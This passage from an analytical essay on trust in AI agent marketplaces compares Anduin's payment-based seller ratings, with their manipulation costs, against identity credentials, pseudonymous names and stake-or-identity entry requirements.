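*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng et al., 2026) avoids trusted starting points by using past purchases. Its dataset contains 66 million x402 payments, worth $6.1 million, collected over 157 days. To rate an unfamiliar seller for a particular buyer, Anduin traces payments from the sellers that buyer already pays to those sellers' other customers, and then to the other sellers those customers pay.

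Suppose a buyer has spent $4 at a translation service. Two other customers have bought from both that service and a new seller. One spent $8 at each, and the other spent $1 at each. The strictest version of Anduin rates the new seller at $4, because a rating can't exceed what the buyer has spent. The version that performed best multiplies the buyer's $4 by the number of shared customers, two, which gives a rating of $8.

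An attacker can create thousands of customers that pay its own seller, and keep the money. Those customers count toward its rating only if they also spend money at a seller the buyer already uses, and the attacker doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker's rating can never exceed what it has spent at such sellers.

They tested the ratings on 813 buyers that later bought from an established seller for the first time. The best version put that seller first for 23.6 per cent of them. Ranking sellers by their number of customers did so for 3.7 per cent. Counting shared customers without looking at the sums did almost as well as Anduin, at 23.2 per cent, but was much cheaper to manipulate:

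| Attacker's aim | Counting shared customers | Anduin's best version |
|---|---|---|
| First place for the biggest buyer | $1.86 | $291 |
| First place for the 79 biggest buyers | $53 | $5,490 |
| First place for all 813 buyers | $358 | $8,259 |
| A place in the top 25 for all 813 buyers | $50 | $554 |

The $8,259 equals 20 per cent of what the 813 buyers had spent in the previous 90 days. But an attacker can choose its victims. The biggest buyer had spent $12,612, so diverting 2.3 per cent of that would recover the $291. The attacker might also get some use out of the services it bought.

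Anduin has no spending limit like AgentValve's, so a buyer that trusts a false rating can lose any amount. The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the buyer's existing sellers, so it doesn't cover a seller that works honestly at first and later promotes a dishonest partner. Payment is also weak evidence of good work, because x402 buyers pay before they see the result. Ramji and colleagues found that 51 per cent of buyer-seller pairs had traded only once, which could mean the buyer was disappointed or had no further need.

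The system also leaves newcomers out. A buyer with no purchases gets no ratings, and a new seller has none until a customer with the right connections tries it. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from a curated list of sellers, which somebody again has to choose.

### Legal identity as a gate

A market could also require every agent's owner to prove who they are. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues describe digital credentials that an issuer signs, an agent holds and a trading partner checks. Regulators could revoke them, and the law could forbid trade with unregistered agents.

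Verified identity would help capable workers without money, because the penalty for cheating would no longer depend on their deposit. A court can order a thief to repay $800 even if the thief never deposited it. Nobody would go to court over a $20 job, but the market could ban the owner and all of the owner's agents. But an identity check doesn't show that an agent is good at its work, as Ramji and colleagues point out, and criminals can use stolen identity documents or shell companies.

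The check also excludes people who have no accepted documents or who live in countries that the checking service doesn't cover. If a check costs $2, a newcomer that earns 50 cents a day in the basic tier must work four days to pay for it. The loss of privacy may do more harm, because on a public blockchain, anyone who learns which addresses belong to an owner can read that owner's past payments and identify many of its customers.

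Friedman and Resnick proposed a way to keep names private but make them hard to replace. An authority gives each person exactly one name for a given market, using cryptography that hides from it who received which name. A ban then lasts, although nobody learns who was banned. The authority still has to confirm that nobody applies twice, so it still controls who can enter. Mistaken bans also last. If verifiers wrongly report a breach in one job out of a thousand, and the first reported breach brings a lifetime ban, an honest worker has a 63 per cent chance of being banned within 1,000 jobs.

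### Letting newcomers choose

A market could let each newcomer choose whether to post a stake, find a sponsor, pay dues or verify an identity, but it would still need to check the work. In the forum discussion of ERC-8004, the standard by De Rossi and colleagues, one participant argued that a small bond gives most applications too little security without a way to verify results and settle disputes. Reputation and identity have the same limitation, because a market can't punish a breach without first establishing that it happened.

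Attackers will choose whichever entry requirement is cheapest for them. Suppose workers can take the $20 job with either a $30 stake or a verified identity, and stolen identities sell for $10. At an 80 per cent chance of detection, the threat of losing a $10 identity deters only thefts worth less than $8, so thieves will buy identities instead of posting stakes. The market could limit workers who verify an identity instead of posting a stake to tasks with less than $8 at risk. An honest newcomer would still be far better off than in the basic tier, where the limit is ten cents.
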